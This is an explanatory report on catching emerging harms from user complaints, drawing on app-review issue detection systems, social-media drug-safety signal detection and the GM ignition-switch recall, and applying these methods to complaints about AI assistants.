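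This wouldn't help with errors caused by a complaint's wording. If a language model always under-grades calm complaints, complaints about medication advice will rank too low however many it grades. To find such errors, the developer needs people to re-read some complaints with low grades as well as all those marked critical. The developer could start with complaints that a classifier predicts are "critical" but that were graded lower, since Wang and colleagues found the 18 missed deaths by examining such disagreements.

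## Tracking new problems in app reviews from version to version

Even with perfect grades, a severity list describes only an average over the period its complaints cover. If an assistant's medication advice became dangerous last Tuesday, a model fitted to six months of complaints would rank that theme about where it did before. To give early warning, the software has to compare new complaints with older ones and identify differences too large to be chance.

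Cuiyun Gao, a software engineering researcher, has worked with colleagues to build several systems that compare app reviews from version to version. The systems look for software faults and don't grade severity, but they show how such a comparison works and how hard it is to test. *Online App Review Analysis for Identifying Emerging Issues* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first, IDEA. It treats the reviews of each app version as one batch and flags themes whose wording has changed sharply since the previous version.

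### Carrying themes from one version to the next

If a developer fitted LDA separately to each version, theme 4 in one version might have nothing to do with theme 4 in the next. An online topic model avoids this by starting each fit from the earlier themes. It gives every theme a prior, an initial estimate of its word probabilities, and the new reviews then revise it. An older method called online LDA (OLDA) takes the prior from the previous version alone. IDEA combines the last three versions:

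βₜ = γ₁φₜ₋₁ + γ₂φₜ₋₂ + γ₃φₜ₋₃

Here βₜ is the theme's prior for version t, φₜ₋₁ holds its word probabilities in the version before, and the weights γ add up to one. To set the weights, IDEA scores how closely the theme in each older version matches the prior it used for the previous version, by multiplying the two probabilities for each word and adding up the products. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the three exponentials. This is meant to give less weight to a version with odd or noisy reviews.

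The formula probably does little of this, because word probabilities are small. If the three scores were 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, the weights would be 34.0%, 33.3% and 32.7%, which is close to a plain average. Averaging three versions may still help, because it smooths some of the noise in short reviews.

A theme's meaning can also change between versions. In Gao and colleagues' case study of YouTube, the top label for theme 3 was "playback error" in version 11.07, "battery drain" in 11.10 and "performance improvement" in 11.11. Gao and colleagues describe the themes' general meanings as consistent, but that seems doubtful for theme 3. A developer tracking the severity of such a theme couldn't tell whether the problem had become worse or the theme now covered a different one.

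### Scoring an unusual change

IDEA measures how much a theme has changed with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical sets of word probabilities and grows as they differ. If p and q are the old and new probabilities and m is their average, then

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

Suppose the medication theme had only three words:

| Word | Previous version | New version | Average |
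|---|---|---|---|
| dose | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| pharmacist | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| bled | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The first sum is 0.163 and the second 0.072, so the divergence is 0.118. To test whether that is unusual, IDEA takes the divergences of all ten themes over the last three versions, 30 numbers, and sets the alarm threshold at their mean plus 1.25 standard deviations. If their mean were 0.06 and their standard deviation 0.04, the threshold would be 0.11, and IDEA would flag the theme.

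Gao and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.25 so that about 10% of themes would trigger an alarm. With ten themes, IDEA therefore flags about one per version even if nothing has gone wrong.

The score also doesn't account for volume. If complaints about medication tripled but used the same words, the divergence would stay near zero. This doesn't fit how Gao and colleagues define an emerging issue, as one that users rarely mentioned before but that a significant share of reviews now mention. IDEA might well detect a new kind of drug error but miss a familiar one that was becoming common.

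### Giving the theme a readable label

IDEA labels each theme with three phrases and three sentences from the reviews, because a developer can do little with a list of single words such as "video", "work" and "go". Each phrase is a pair of neighbouring words that occur together more often than chance would predict.

Each candidate label gets a score with two parts. The first is higher if the label's words are typical of the theme and lower if they are also typical of the other themes. The second is higher if the label comes from long reviews with low ratings. It equals exp(−r / ln h), where r is the average star rating of the reviews containing the label and h is their average length in words. For a label from 20-word reviews, the second part is 0.72 if the reviews give one star and 0.19 if they give five.

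This works well for crashes. But the review from the invented user who gave a companion chatbot five stars and stopped seeing a therapist would be unlikely to supply a label for its theme, so someone could read that theme's labels without learning what the reviews in it described.

### How often the alarms matched a fix

Gao and colleagues tested IDEA on 164,026 reviews of six apps, covering 89 versions. They compared the themes from each version with the changelog of the next, the short public note in which developers list what they changed. Precision is the share of flagged issues that matched something in that changelog. These are the results with sentences as labels:

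| App | Reviews | Versions | Precision, IDEA | Precision, OLDA | Recall, IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA Radar | 8,363 | 16 | 0.476 | 0.482 | 0.639 |
| YouTube | 37,718 | 33 | 0.628 | 0.578 | 0.666 |
| Viber | 17,126 | 8 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.651 |
| Clean Master | 44,327 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.434 |
| eBay | 35,483 | 9 | 0.646 | 0.500 | 0.527 |
| SwiftKey | 21,009 | 16 | 0.583 | 0.367 | 0.700 |

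On average, IDEA had a precision of 0.604 and a recall of 0.603, compared with 0.407 and 0.560 for OLDA. The F-score, which combines the two, was 0.585 for IDEA and 0.431 for OLDA.

Recall here is the share of key terms in the changelog that matched the labels of any theme, whether or not IDEA had flagged that theme. A fix for a log-in fault counts as found if one of the ten themes was about logging in, even if IDEA raised no alarm. The study therefore gives no estimate of how many real problems the alarms caught. Some of the precision figures also come from very few alarms. Clean Master had seven versions and about one alarm per version, so its precision of 0.667 is based on a handful of cases.

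Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, used IDEA on four of its apps. In July 2017, IDEA helped a team identify an outage in one app's search function. In a survey of 45 Tencent staff, 88.9% considered a precision of 50% to 60% acceptable in practice. They were judging software faults, where a false alarm wastes some staff time and a missed fault drives away some users.

### Adding sentiment

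*Emerging App Issue Identification via Online Joint Sentiment-Topic Tracing* (Gao and colleagues, 2020) presents the second system, MERIT, which finds themes using pairs of words instead of single words. The review "update drains battery" contains three pairs: update and drains, update and battery, drains and battery. The model pools the pairs from all of a version's reviews, which eases LDA's problem with very short texts. Reviews averaged 7.8 words in the data set used in *AOBTM* (2020), which replaced IDEA's original model with a word-pair model.

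MERIT also assigns each pair a sentiment as well as a theme, so it can separate complaints about the battery from praise for it. It raises alarms only on negative themes. On the same six apps, it improved the F-score by 22.3% over the best earlier method. It missed problems that only three reviews mentioned. Gao and colleagues left industrial use for later work.

Limiting alarms to negative themes probably removes a lot of noise, but evidence from WeChat suggests that it would also remove many serious reports. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, studied 50.4 million feedback items from six WeChat services. They manually checked 240 negative, 240 neutral and 240 positive items from each service to judge which ones seemed to report a severe fault. In the main messaging service, 24.2% of negative items seemed to, compared with 22.5% of neutral and 19.6%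 of positive ones. The gaming service was the only one where negative items were clearly more likely to report a severe fault than both neutral and positive items.

### The same task without a topic model

When Tencent's engineers tried IDEA on WeChat, which received around 60,000 reviews a day, IDEA gave different warnings each time they ran it on the same reviews. Belford and colleagues measured the same instability in ordinary topic models. In *Emerging app issue identification from user feedback*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) replaced IDEA with DIVER, a simpler tool that doesn't use themes at the detection stage.

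DIVER measures the share of feedback that contains each frequent word or combination of words, such as "sound" with "video". It compares the share on, for instance, the fourth day after a release with the average for the fourth day after earlier releases and with the average for the preceding days of the same version. It raises an alarm only if the share exceeds both averages by more than 1.2 standard deviations. The comparison with earlier releases filters out words like "update" and "download", which become more common after every release. DIVER then groups similar word combinations into one warning.

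On 181,679 WeChat reviews from early 2018, DIVER's precision was 0.665 and IDEA's was 0.372. DIVER found all 18 issues that senior developers had confirmed, and IDEA found 67.5% of them on average. But the developers had identified those 18 partly by using DIVER, so its recall doesn't account for faults that both they and DIVER missed.

Half of DIVER's false alarms came from feedback that the developers considered uninformative. In one case, 18 users complained that strangers nearby hadn't replied to their greetings. The developers dismissed the complaints because the software was working as designed. Many complaints about an AI companion would also be about software that is working as designed.

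One WeChat fault allows a rough estimate of lead time. Tencent released a test version on 30 June 2017 in which some users couldn't hear the sound in videos. Only ten users complained about it on 1 July, but their complaints made up more than 30% of that version's feedback. After the full release on 5 July, related complaints rose from around 1,000 a day to more than 2,000, and developers noticed the fault on 7 July. According to Gao and colleagues, DIVER could have caught it on 1 July, six days earlier. They worked this out afterwards, for a fault they already knew about, so it shows only that the early feedback contained the signal.

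### What a changelog can confirm

A match with a changelog gives much weaker evidence of early warning than the WeChat case. YouTube released version 11.10 on 22 March 2016 and version 11.11 on 29 March. If IDEA flagged a problem in the reviews of 11.10 and the changelog of 11.11 listed a fix, the complaints came at most a week before the fix. Developers need time to write and test a fix, so they had probably learned of the problem by the time these complaints appeared, perhaps before the first one. The match shows that users and developers were concerned about the same thing at about the same time, but not who knew first.

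Haering, Stanik and Maalej (2021), in *Automatically Matching Bug Reports With Related App Reviews*, used a better record for this purpose, the issue trackers in which developers log faults. They built software to match users' problem reports with logged faults in four open-source apps. They then checked by hand 91 problem reports for which the software found no match. In 47 of these, users had described the problem before developers logged it. This is direct evidence that complaints can come first, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the 91 included only reports that the software had failed to match.

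The changelog test counts a real problem as a false alarm if the developer hadn't acknowledged it, which lowers IDEA's score most on the harms that matter most here. For example, IDEA flagged "battery drain" for YouTube 11.10, and the next changelog didn't mention it, although posts about the battery in YouTube's user forum rose suddenly around May 2016. Gao and colleagues conclude that their precision figures are a lower bound. That would be fair if missing changelog entries were the only source of error, but their matching was automatic and fairly loose, so some matches may be accidental.

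The test also affects how the systems are designed. Gao and colleagues chose a window of three versions because it scored best against the changelogs. A system tuned this way learns to find what developers like to announce. Few companies would say, in a note meant to attract users, that their assistant no longer tells people ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners. Later systems have been tested the same way. In *Emerging topic identification from app reviews via adaptive online biterm topic modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues scored their system against the changelogs of six apps and reported an F-score 0.061 higher than the baseline with sentence labels and 0.126 higher with phrase labels.

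The 2025 WeChat study is closer to a test that could work for safety. Jiang and colleagues collected 509 internal tickets for faults that users had reported, and grouped them into five levels of severity. More severe faults generally drew more feedback, but one fault in the second most severe level had only 15 reports, while one in the least severe level had 10,500. An alarm based only on the number of reports would probably have missed the more severe fault.

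### An alarm on severity

A developer would therefore need two alarms for each theme, one for a rise in volume and one for a rise in the theme coefficient. The coefficient rose, for example, when the Kayak app's bug reports became harsher while their volume stayed steady.

The second alarm works only if the themes' words stay fixed between refits. IDEA's test for changed wording could run separately to detect subjects the fixed themes don't cover.

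The severity alarm also needs many graded complaints. Suppose grades in the medication theme run from 0 to 3, with a standard deviation of 0.9. With ten graded complaints a week, the weekly average has a standard error of 0.28, so it would have to rise by about 0.85 to be three standard errors above normal. With all 31 complaints graded, a rise of about 0.5 would be enough.

The volume alarm should use complaints per million conversations rather than shares of feedback, which DIVER uses. A share can hide a harm when a large, trivial fault adds many other complaints. If log-in complaints doubled in the invented week, the share of feedback about medication would fall from 0.30% to 0.21%. Medication complaints could then rise by 40% without their share exceeding its usual level.

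### Testing many themes every week

Suppose the company tracks 40 themes and checks each one weekly for a rise in volume and a rise in severity, for a total of 80 tests a week. If nothing has really changed and the weekly variation follows a normal curve, the number of false alarms depends on the threshold. The last column assumes that the medication theme normally gets 31 complaints a week, with a standard deviation of √31, or about 5.6.

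| Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of a false alarm per test | False alarms per week | False alarms per year | Medication complaints needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (as in IDEA) | 10.6% | 8.4 | 439 | 38 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.8 | 95 | 43 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.1 | 6 | 48 |

At IDEA's threshold, a reviewer who read 25 complaints per alarm at four minutes each would spend 14 hours a week on false alarms. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would eliminate nearly all of that work, but a real 50% increase in medication complaints, to about 46, would then go undetected in its first week more than half the time.

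Small themes trigger more false alarms than the table suggests, because small counts don't follow a normal curve. Conversations about suicide draw an average of nine complaints a week, with a standard deviation of three. By chance alone, the count would reach 18 in about 0.5% of weeks, four times as often as the normal curve predicts.

A developer could require both alarms to go off together, much as DIVER requires two comparisons to agree. Even with a threshold of 1.25 standard deviations, this would produce only about one false alarm every two weeks if volume and severity varied independently. But it would miss themes that rose in volume or severity alone. Requiring the same alarm two weeks in a row would leave about 0.9 false alarms a week, but would delay warnings by a week.

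The severity ranking offers a better compromise, because the company can accept more false alarms on themes where a miss would be worse. With a threshold of two standard deviations for the five most severe themes and three for the other 35, it would get about 17 false alarms a year. Medication advice would keep the more sensitive threshold, while complaints about logging in would have to rise a lot before anyone investigated them.

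### Which version answered the user?

Anthropic has twice described how hard it is to notice a change in complaints about an AI assistant, though both cases involved faults in quality rather than safety. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August. At first, the company struggled to distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs.

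In an engineering post from April 2026, Anthropic describes a similar problem with reports that it began investigating in early March. At first, neither its staff's use of the product nor its internal tests reproduced the faults. Several changes had reached different groups of users on different schedules, so together they looked like a vague general decline. One change was an instruction to be less wordy, which the company added on 16 April and removed on 20 April because it had made Claude's coding worse.

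IDEA and DIVER both rely on knowing which version of an app each reviewer used. For an AI assistant, the app's version number isn't enough, because the developer can change the model or its instructions without releasing a new version of the app. The developer would need to record which model and instructions produced the answer behind each complaint.

Suppose a change reaches 5% of users and triples their complaints about medication. The weekly total rises from 31 to about 34, well within normal variation. Among the affected users, expected complaints rise from 1.6 to 4.7 a week, and without the change, five or more would occur in only about 2% of weeks. Counting these users separately makes the increase much easier to detect, but splitting all 40 themes by configuration multiplies the number of tests, so the company has to raise its thresholds again.

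## Drug side effects on social media: a test of early warning

Regulators publish the date when they add a side effect to a drug's label, so researchers can check whether patients had posted about the problem earlier. App changelogs allow only a much looser comparison. Several teams have run this check on drugs, with mostly discouraging results for general-purpose social media but more hopeful ones for patient forums.

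Public posts give an early warning only if they reveal a side effect before existing reporting databases do. Doctors, patients and manufacturers already report suspected side effects to regulators. In the United States, these reports go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which received more than two million in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026). The World Health Organization's VigiBase collects such reports from around the world.

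### Comparing reports without a count of patients

A report database doesn't record the people who took a drug without trouble, so it can't give a rate of harm. Disproportionality analysis gets around this by comparing the mix of side effects reported for one drug with the mix for all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports of bleeding | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
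| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides bleeding's share of drug A's reports by its share of the other drugs' reports:

PRR = (40 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 4

Bleeding therefore makes up four times as large a share of the reports for drug A. A drug with few other side effects would also have a high ratio, so this doesn't mean drug A makes bleeding four times as likely.

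Another statistic, the information component, compares the number of reports with the number expected if drug and side effect were unrelated. For drug A, the expected number is 1,000 × 1,040 / 101,000 = 10.3, and

IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)) = log₂(40.5 / 10.8) = 1.9

Adding 0.5 to both numbers prevents tiny counts from producing extreme scores. A single report where 0.1 was expected is ten times the expected number, but its information component is only 1.3.

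### WEB-RADR's test on Twitter and Facebook

WEB-RADR, a project funded by the European Union and drug companies, tested whether these statistics would work on social media. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) used two reference sets of real side effects, with an index date for when each side effect was recognised. One set, compiled earlier by Harpaz and colleagues, held 62 changes to US drug labels, and the project's own set held 200 validated safety signals. Together they covered 75 drugs.

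Caster and colleagues retrieved 4.3 million posts about the drugs in the project's own set and 2.0 million about those in the Harpaz set, all from March 2012 to March 2015. Software looked for a drug and a side effect in each post, mainly by matching the text against a list of known phrases. It also scored how likely each post was to describe a side effect, and 690,492 posts passed the cut-off. The researchers treated the matches like reports to a regulator and calculated disproportionality statistics and simple counts. They did the same with VigiBase reports from the same period.

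| Reference set | AUC, Twitter and Facebook | AUC, VigiBase | Found before index date, Twitter and Facebook | Found before index date, VigiBase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB-RADR (200) | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Harpaz (62) | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

The AUCs for the posts were all close to 0.5, which means the posts distinguished real side effects from false ones about as well as chance. This casts doubt on the 31 early detections, because a method that guesses at random will flag some real side effects early by luck. The method tested here probably flagged a similar share of the false ones.

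VigiBase wasn't very accurate either, and it missed at least two thirds of the side effects before their index dates. The comparison may still favour VigiBase, because regulators discover many side effects through the kind of report it collects. A side effect that only social media could reveal would be less likely to enter a reference set.

### Was the phrase matching to blame?

Caster and colleagues concluded that broad monitoring of Twitter and Facebook "performs poorly" with the methods then available for recognising side effects, and advised against doing it at the expense of other safety work. They acknowledged weaknesses in their own recognition software. Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, call the software's string matching extremely basic even for its time. They argue that it severely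 undermines Caster's conclusion, because patients describe symptoms in slang and everyday language that a fixed list of terms will often miss.

The objection is reasonable, but a smaller study suggests that better matching would have solved only part of the problem. In *Evaluation of Facebook and Twitter Monitoring to Detect Safety Signals*, Pierce, Bouri and colleagues (2017) looked for ten recent FDA safety signals using a dictionary that curators had built over four years. It matched 8,857 everyday phrases to medical terms, such as "I look like a lobster" to the term for reddened skin. They also trained a classifier on more than 360,000 hand-sorted posts and had people review the results.

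The study started with 935,246 posts, and the classifier marked 98,252 of them as possible side effects. After three months of manual review, 13 posts seemed to describe one of the ten problems. An independent medical reviewer judged that the product was at least a possible cause in six of them, and those six concerned only two products.

One was a spray sunscreen that could catch fire on the skin. The first Facebook post appeared on 1 June 2012, 18 days before the first FDA report on 19 June. But both social media posts passed on a story about someone else, and local television covered it on 3 June, so watching the news would have given almost as early a warning.

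The other pair was dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug, and vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The lead time depends on which FDA date is used for comparison. The first relevant tweet came 151 days after the first report to the FDA, but 497 days before the FDA recognised the signal. A single tweet is weak evidence, though, and the FDA had ten reports by the time it acted.

Pierce and colleagues suggest that the other eight problems were missing because they were serious. A patient with a severe reaction may prefer not to discuss it in public, and usually sees a doctor, who may report it. Many of the ten also required a medical diagnosis, which patients couldn't have made themselves, and better software can't extract a diagnosis that isn't in the posts.

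Some of the rejected posts are more encouraging for a list ranked by severity. Three users of ziprasidone, an antipsychotic, described severe allergic reactions or an emergency, and one had gone to hospital within eight hours of a dose. These posts predated the FDA's signal for DRESS, a dangerous reaction to the drug, but were too vague to count as cases of it. The medical reviewers still said they would always want to see such reports, and that seriousness should be a signal in its own right. A model trained on severity grades could rank these posts highly without identifying the illness.

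### Better results on patient forums

Researchers have had more success with websites where patients discuss their treatment. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 14 studies. Nine reported signals three months to nine years before regulators acted, and eight of those relied mostly on health forums. In one, forum posts linked statins to memory and thinking problems nine years before the FDA changed the label in 2012.

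Most of these studies looked back at side effects that regulators had already confirmed, which makes early detection look easier than it is. In one study, a method based on Twitter posts and web searches could detect problems with 30 of 46 drugs before the FDA's alert. But all 46 drugs had received an alert, so the study did not measure how often the method would have flagged a safe drug.

A study of Yahoo health groups came closer to a real forecast. It trained a classifier to recognise drugs on a regulatory watchlist, then ranked drugs by how much their discussions resembled those of watchlist drugs. The weight-loss drug sibutramine ranked fifth, although it wasn't on the watchlist, and regulators later withdrew it because of heart attacks and strokes. The ranking resembles a severity-ordered list, but one success near the top doesn't show how many of the other high-ranked drugs were false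 alarms.

*Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) also studied sibutramine, using a Granger test, which checks whether past posts improve a forecast of future FDA reports beyond what past reports already predict. Posts about heart problems on the review site AskaPatient helped to predict FDA reports 11 months later. However, the analysis had only 270 posts about the drug over 14 years, about 19 a year, so a few posts could have greatly affected the result.

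In the same study, people who posted about the cholesterol drug atorvastatin were 54 years old on average, while the patients in FDA reports were 64. Of the posts about pain, 2.5% described a serious event, compared with 38.2% of the FDA reports. Ranking side effects by severity from the posts alone could therefore give misleading results for the older patients.

In Golder and colleagues' review, 47 of the 60 studies that compared social media with another source supported using it as a supplement. Nine found that it revealed side effects earlier, while three found that monitoring it wouldn't do so. These totals alone shouldn't decide the question, because the reviewers didn't grade the studies' quality and more than half of them covered ten drugs or fewer. Only six studies tried to remove bots. WEB-RADR deserves more weight on whether a system can scan for everything at once, since it tested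 262 side effects and measured performance on false ones.

Narrower uses look more promising. The WEB-RADR researchers thought posts could help with subjects that ordinary reports cover badly, such as drugs taken during pregnancy. In France, the Vigi4Med project collected 60 million posts from 22 medical forums and checked 5,149 by hand for side effects of six drugs. The forum posts described less serious side effects and gave less information than official reports, but they contained more unexpected side effects. For an AI developer, this suggests monitoring communities where people discuss companion chatbots or health advice, rather than everything people post about the product.

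### Language models improve the matching

A current language model can recognise a symptom without a list of phrases. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking*, used one to extract side effects from 466,525 Reddit posts and 60,782 reviews on the health site WebMD. For the antidepressant sertraline, they compared the date of each side effect's first mention on either site with the date of its first FDA report. Many side effects appeared on the sites hundreds of days earlier, though some appeared in the FDA data first.

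These lead times are probably too long. The FDA records in the study begin in 2005, but sertraline had been sold in the United States since the early 1990s, so the "first" FDA report in the data may have come more than a decade after the real one. The study also dated each side effect by a single mention, and someone will have mentioned almost any common symptom early on in a collection this large. A monitoring system would have to wait for enough mentions to distinguish a side effect from a coincidence.

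Yu and colleagues also caution that the gaps may reflect administrative delays, coding practices or when patients choose to discuss symptoms, and shouldn't count as proof that online communities detect risks earlier.

In their tests against doctors' annotations, the model they chose, GPT-4.1-mini, had an F-score of 0.858 for naming side effects but only 0.571 for judging their severity, a weakness that matters for severity ranking. Much newer models would probably do better, but posts often leave out the details needed to judge severity.

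Few researchers have tested such models as alarms that run week by week. *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media*, a literature review from February 2026, found that most systems treat posts as independent and that complete detectors that account for time are still rare. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) uses a language model to build a dated reference set for signal detection, which could make a test like WEB-RADR's easier to repeat.

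### The cases nobody reports

Official reports miss most side effects. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and Shakir that put under-reporting at 94%, with similar rates in hospitals and the community. Even very severe reactions can go unreported. In Canada, only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme over six years, but one Australian centre had reports for 71.6% of its patients with severe drug-related skin reactions.

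Nobody knows the corresponding rate for AI assistants. If it were also 94%, the 31 medication complaints in the invented week would represent about 517 cases.

Under-reporting doesn't necessarily distort disproportionality statistics. If people reported a tenth as many problems of every kind, the counts for drug A would fall to 4 and 96, and those for the other drugs to 100 and 9,900. The PRR would still be 4. The information component would fall from 1.9 to 1.6 because smaller counts provide weaker evidence.

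The ratio also changes little if people are more willing to report one side effect than others, provided this applies to every drug. Doubling all the bleeding reports in the table lowers the PRR from 4 to 3.9. But if people report bleeding twice as readily for drug A alone, the drug's bleeding reports rise to 80 and its PRR to 7.7, even though it is no more dangerous. A real increase in harm could produce the same figures.

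Complaints about AI could easily be biased in the opposite direction. Users might complain about a cold, unhelpful answer on suicide but not about a warm one that encouraged their plan, so the more dangerous behaviour could have the lower ratio.

### Reports that follow the news

Publicity often increases reports of a particular side effect from a particular drug. In New Zealand, many patients taking the antidepressant venlafaxine had to switch to a generic version. According to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, the national monitoring centre received an average of six reports a month before any media coverage. The average rose to 25.5 after newspaper stories and 79 in the months with television coverage. Some of the extra reports may have described real symptoms that patients developed because they expected them (a nocebo effect).

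Official warnings can do the same. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* describes how reports in France of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after a warning in 2001. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* found a jump in FDA reports of hair loss with semaglutide and tirzepatide around the time the FDA flagged the problem, and couldn't rule out media attention as the cause.

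Social media posts can respond even more strongly, because users also share the news itself. Lee and colleagues describe a study of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in which posts about heart problems tended to increase with regulatory action. Only 10 of the study's 2,537 posts described the writer's own experience.

A company testing its complaint model on past data should therefore count only complaints made before the first news story or official warning about a harm. Otherwise, a widely covered lawsuit could both cause a sharp rise in complaints about suicide and prompt a regulator to act, and the model would appear to have predicted the regulator's action. The company could also check when the conversation behind each complaint took place. Old conversations that users report only after a news story can still reveal harm, but they don't show that the harm is increasing.

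### Applying the method to AI assistants

Disproportionality analysis would transfer to AI complaints fairly easily, with the model's configuration in place of the drug and a theme in place of the side effect. Suppose a configuration change reaches 5% of users, who make 526 complaints in a week, five of them about medication. Everyone else makes 9,937 complaints, 29 about medication. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is (5 / 526) / (29 / 9,937), or about 3.3, which would justify reading those five complaints.

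For a developer, complaints per million conversations are still the better measure. The PRR is more useful to outside researchers, who rarely have usage figures but could compare the mix of complaints about ChatGPT with the mix for Claude and Gemini. They would miss any harm that is equally common across all three, because the ratio would stay near 1.

Drugs are easier to monitor than AI assistants because they stay the same. Dronedarone tablets contained the same compound in 2012 as in 2010, so the FDA could add up reports over 21 months. An assistant can change several times in that period. A harmful change that lasted only four days, as Anthropic's instruction to be less wordy did, would be over before reports could accumulate that slowly. Reports could still accumulate about a harm that persisted through many versions. Complaints about car defects are also easier to add up, since they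 usually concern a particular model and year.

A drug also has a dose, so researchers can check whether people who take more suffer more harm. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is probably how much or how long someone uses it. The developer can measure this, but few complaints mention it.

Drug safety staff also share a vocabulary, MedDRA, an international medical dictionary with five levels. Reports to the FDA use its terms, so "stomach problems" and similar phrases can count as one type of event. AI harms have no standard equivalent. One company might label a complaint "emotional reliance" and another might label it "companion misuse", while the user might write only that a chatbot is the only one who understands them. A topic model can group such complaints without a dictionary, which avoids the main weakness of WEB-RADR's matching. But its themes can change when the company refits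 it, and two companies' themes may not match. Companies would need to agree on a fixed list of harms and assign complaints to it before anyone could combine their data as VigiBase combines reports from different countries.

However, AI developers can investigate a single report more easily than drug regulators can. To test whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors may stop the drug and, if it is safe to do so, give it again. A developer with the original conversation can send the same question to the same model a hundred times and count the dangerous answers. In the blood-thinner case, this could confirm the fault within hours of the first complaint, without waiting for enough reports to calculate a ratio. Repeating a question would work less well for a user who had gradually become dependent on a companion chatbot over several months, because no single answer might look dangerous.

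## The General Motors ignition switch: complaints that were filed and missed

From 2003, owners of small General Motors (GM) cars told the US road-safety agency that their engines cut out while they were driving. Other owners of the same cars reported airbags that didn't inflate in crashes. A faulty ignition switch could cause both problems, but GM didn't begin recalling the cars until February 2014. The case is a hard test for a severity-ranked list of themes because only complaints that looked minor revealed the cause.

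### One switch, two failures

The ignition switch turned too easily. If a driver's knee or a heavy key ring moved it from "run" to "accessory", the engine stopped and the car lost its power steering, power brakes and airbags. The same defect could therefore be reported as an annoying stall if the driver managed to restart the car, or as an airbag failure if the car hit a tree. A driver who crashed might never learn that the switch had moved.

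GM commissioned the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall took so long. According to his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), one engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification. Other engineers knew about the stalls from the start of production but didn't consider them a safety issue. Those who investigated the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 didn't know that the airbags would fail when the key was in the "accessory" position.

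GM at first acknowledged at least 13 deaths, as MPR News reported in *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General.

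### How the reports were coded

NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models between January 2003 and the recall. Only 72 indicated an injury and three a death. It also received reports from GM, which had to assign each one to a broad category. The Inspector General's auditors found that very similar descriptions ended up under different codes:

| Date | What the report described | Code |
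|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | An owner's Saturn Ion shut off three times when a knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and "Headlights: Switch" |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's Cobalt stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | "Engine and Engine Cooling" |
| February 2007 | A GM bulletin warned that keys could turn by accident and cut the electrical systems | "Steering" |
| May 2007 | A GM employee's Pontiac Solstice turned off when a knee hit the key ring | "Electrical" |

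NHTSA's contractors chose the codes in the first row, and GM chose the rest. Anyone counting complaints by code would have seen what looked like four small, unrelated problems.

Some owners had worked out the cause themselves. In June 2005, one sent NHTSA a copy of a letter to GM about a Cobalt that had shut off three times. A service manager had reproduced the fault by hitting the keychain with his knee, and the owner warned that it could lead to "an accident or death". GM's own safety team had less success when it tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park (Insurance Journal, 2014).

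### The investigation that never opened

In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper's report linked a fatal Cobalt crash to complaints filed with NHTSA. The airbags hadn't opened, and the ignition switch appeared to have been in "accessory". A search of NHTSA's website had turned up five complaints about Cobalts switching off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The report concluded that the key had probably turned and disabled the airbags.

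GM gave this report to NHTSA in June 2007. Two employees reviewed it, but neither recorded the link. That September, a NHTSA screener proposed investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel declined the proposal in November without documenting its reasons. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed the failures on drivers not wearing seatbelts and on cars leaving the road. An airbag investigator had also argued that the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars.

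The panel asked for the issue to be monitored, but the screener responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010, another screener reconsidered the proposal, then dropped it because the rate of airbag complaints was falling. A year later, NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints but fourth for deaths and second for injuries. Ranking by severity worked better than ranking by volume here, but no investigation followed.

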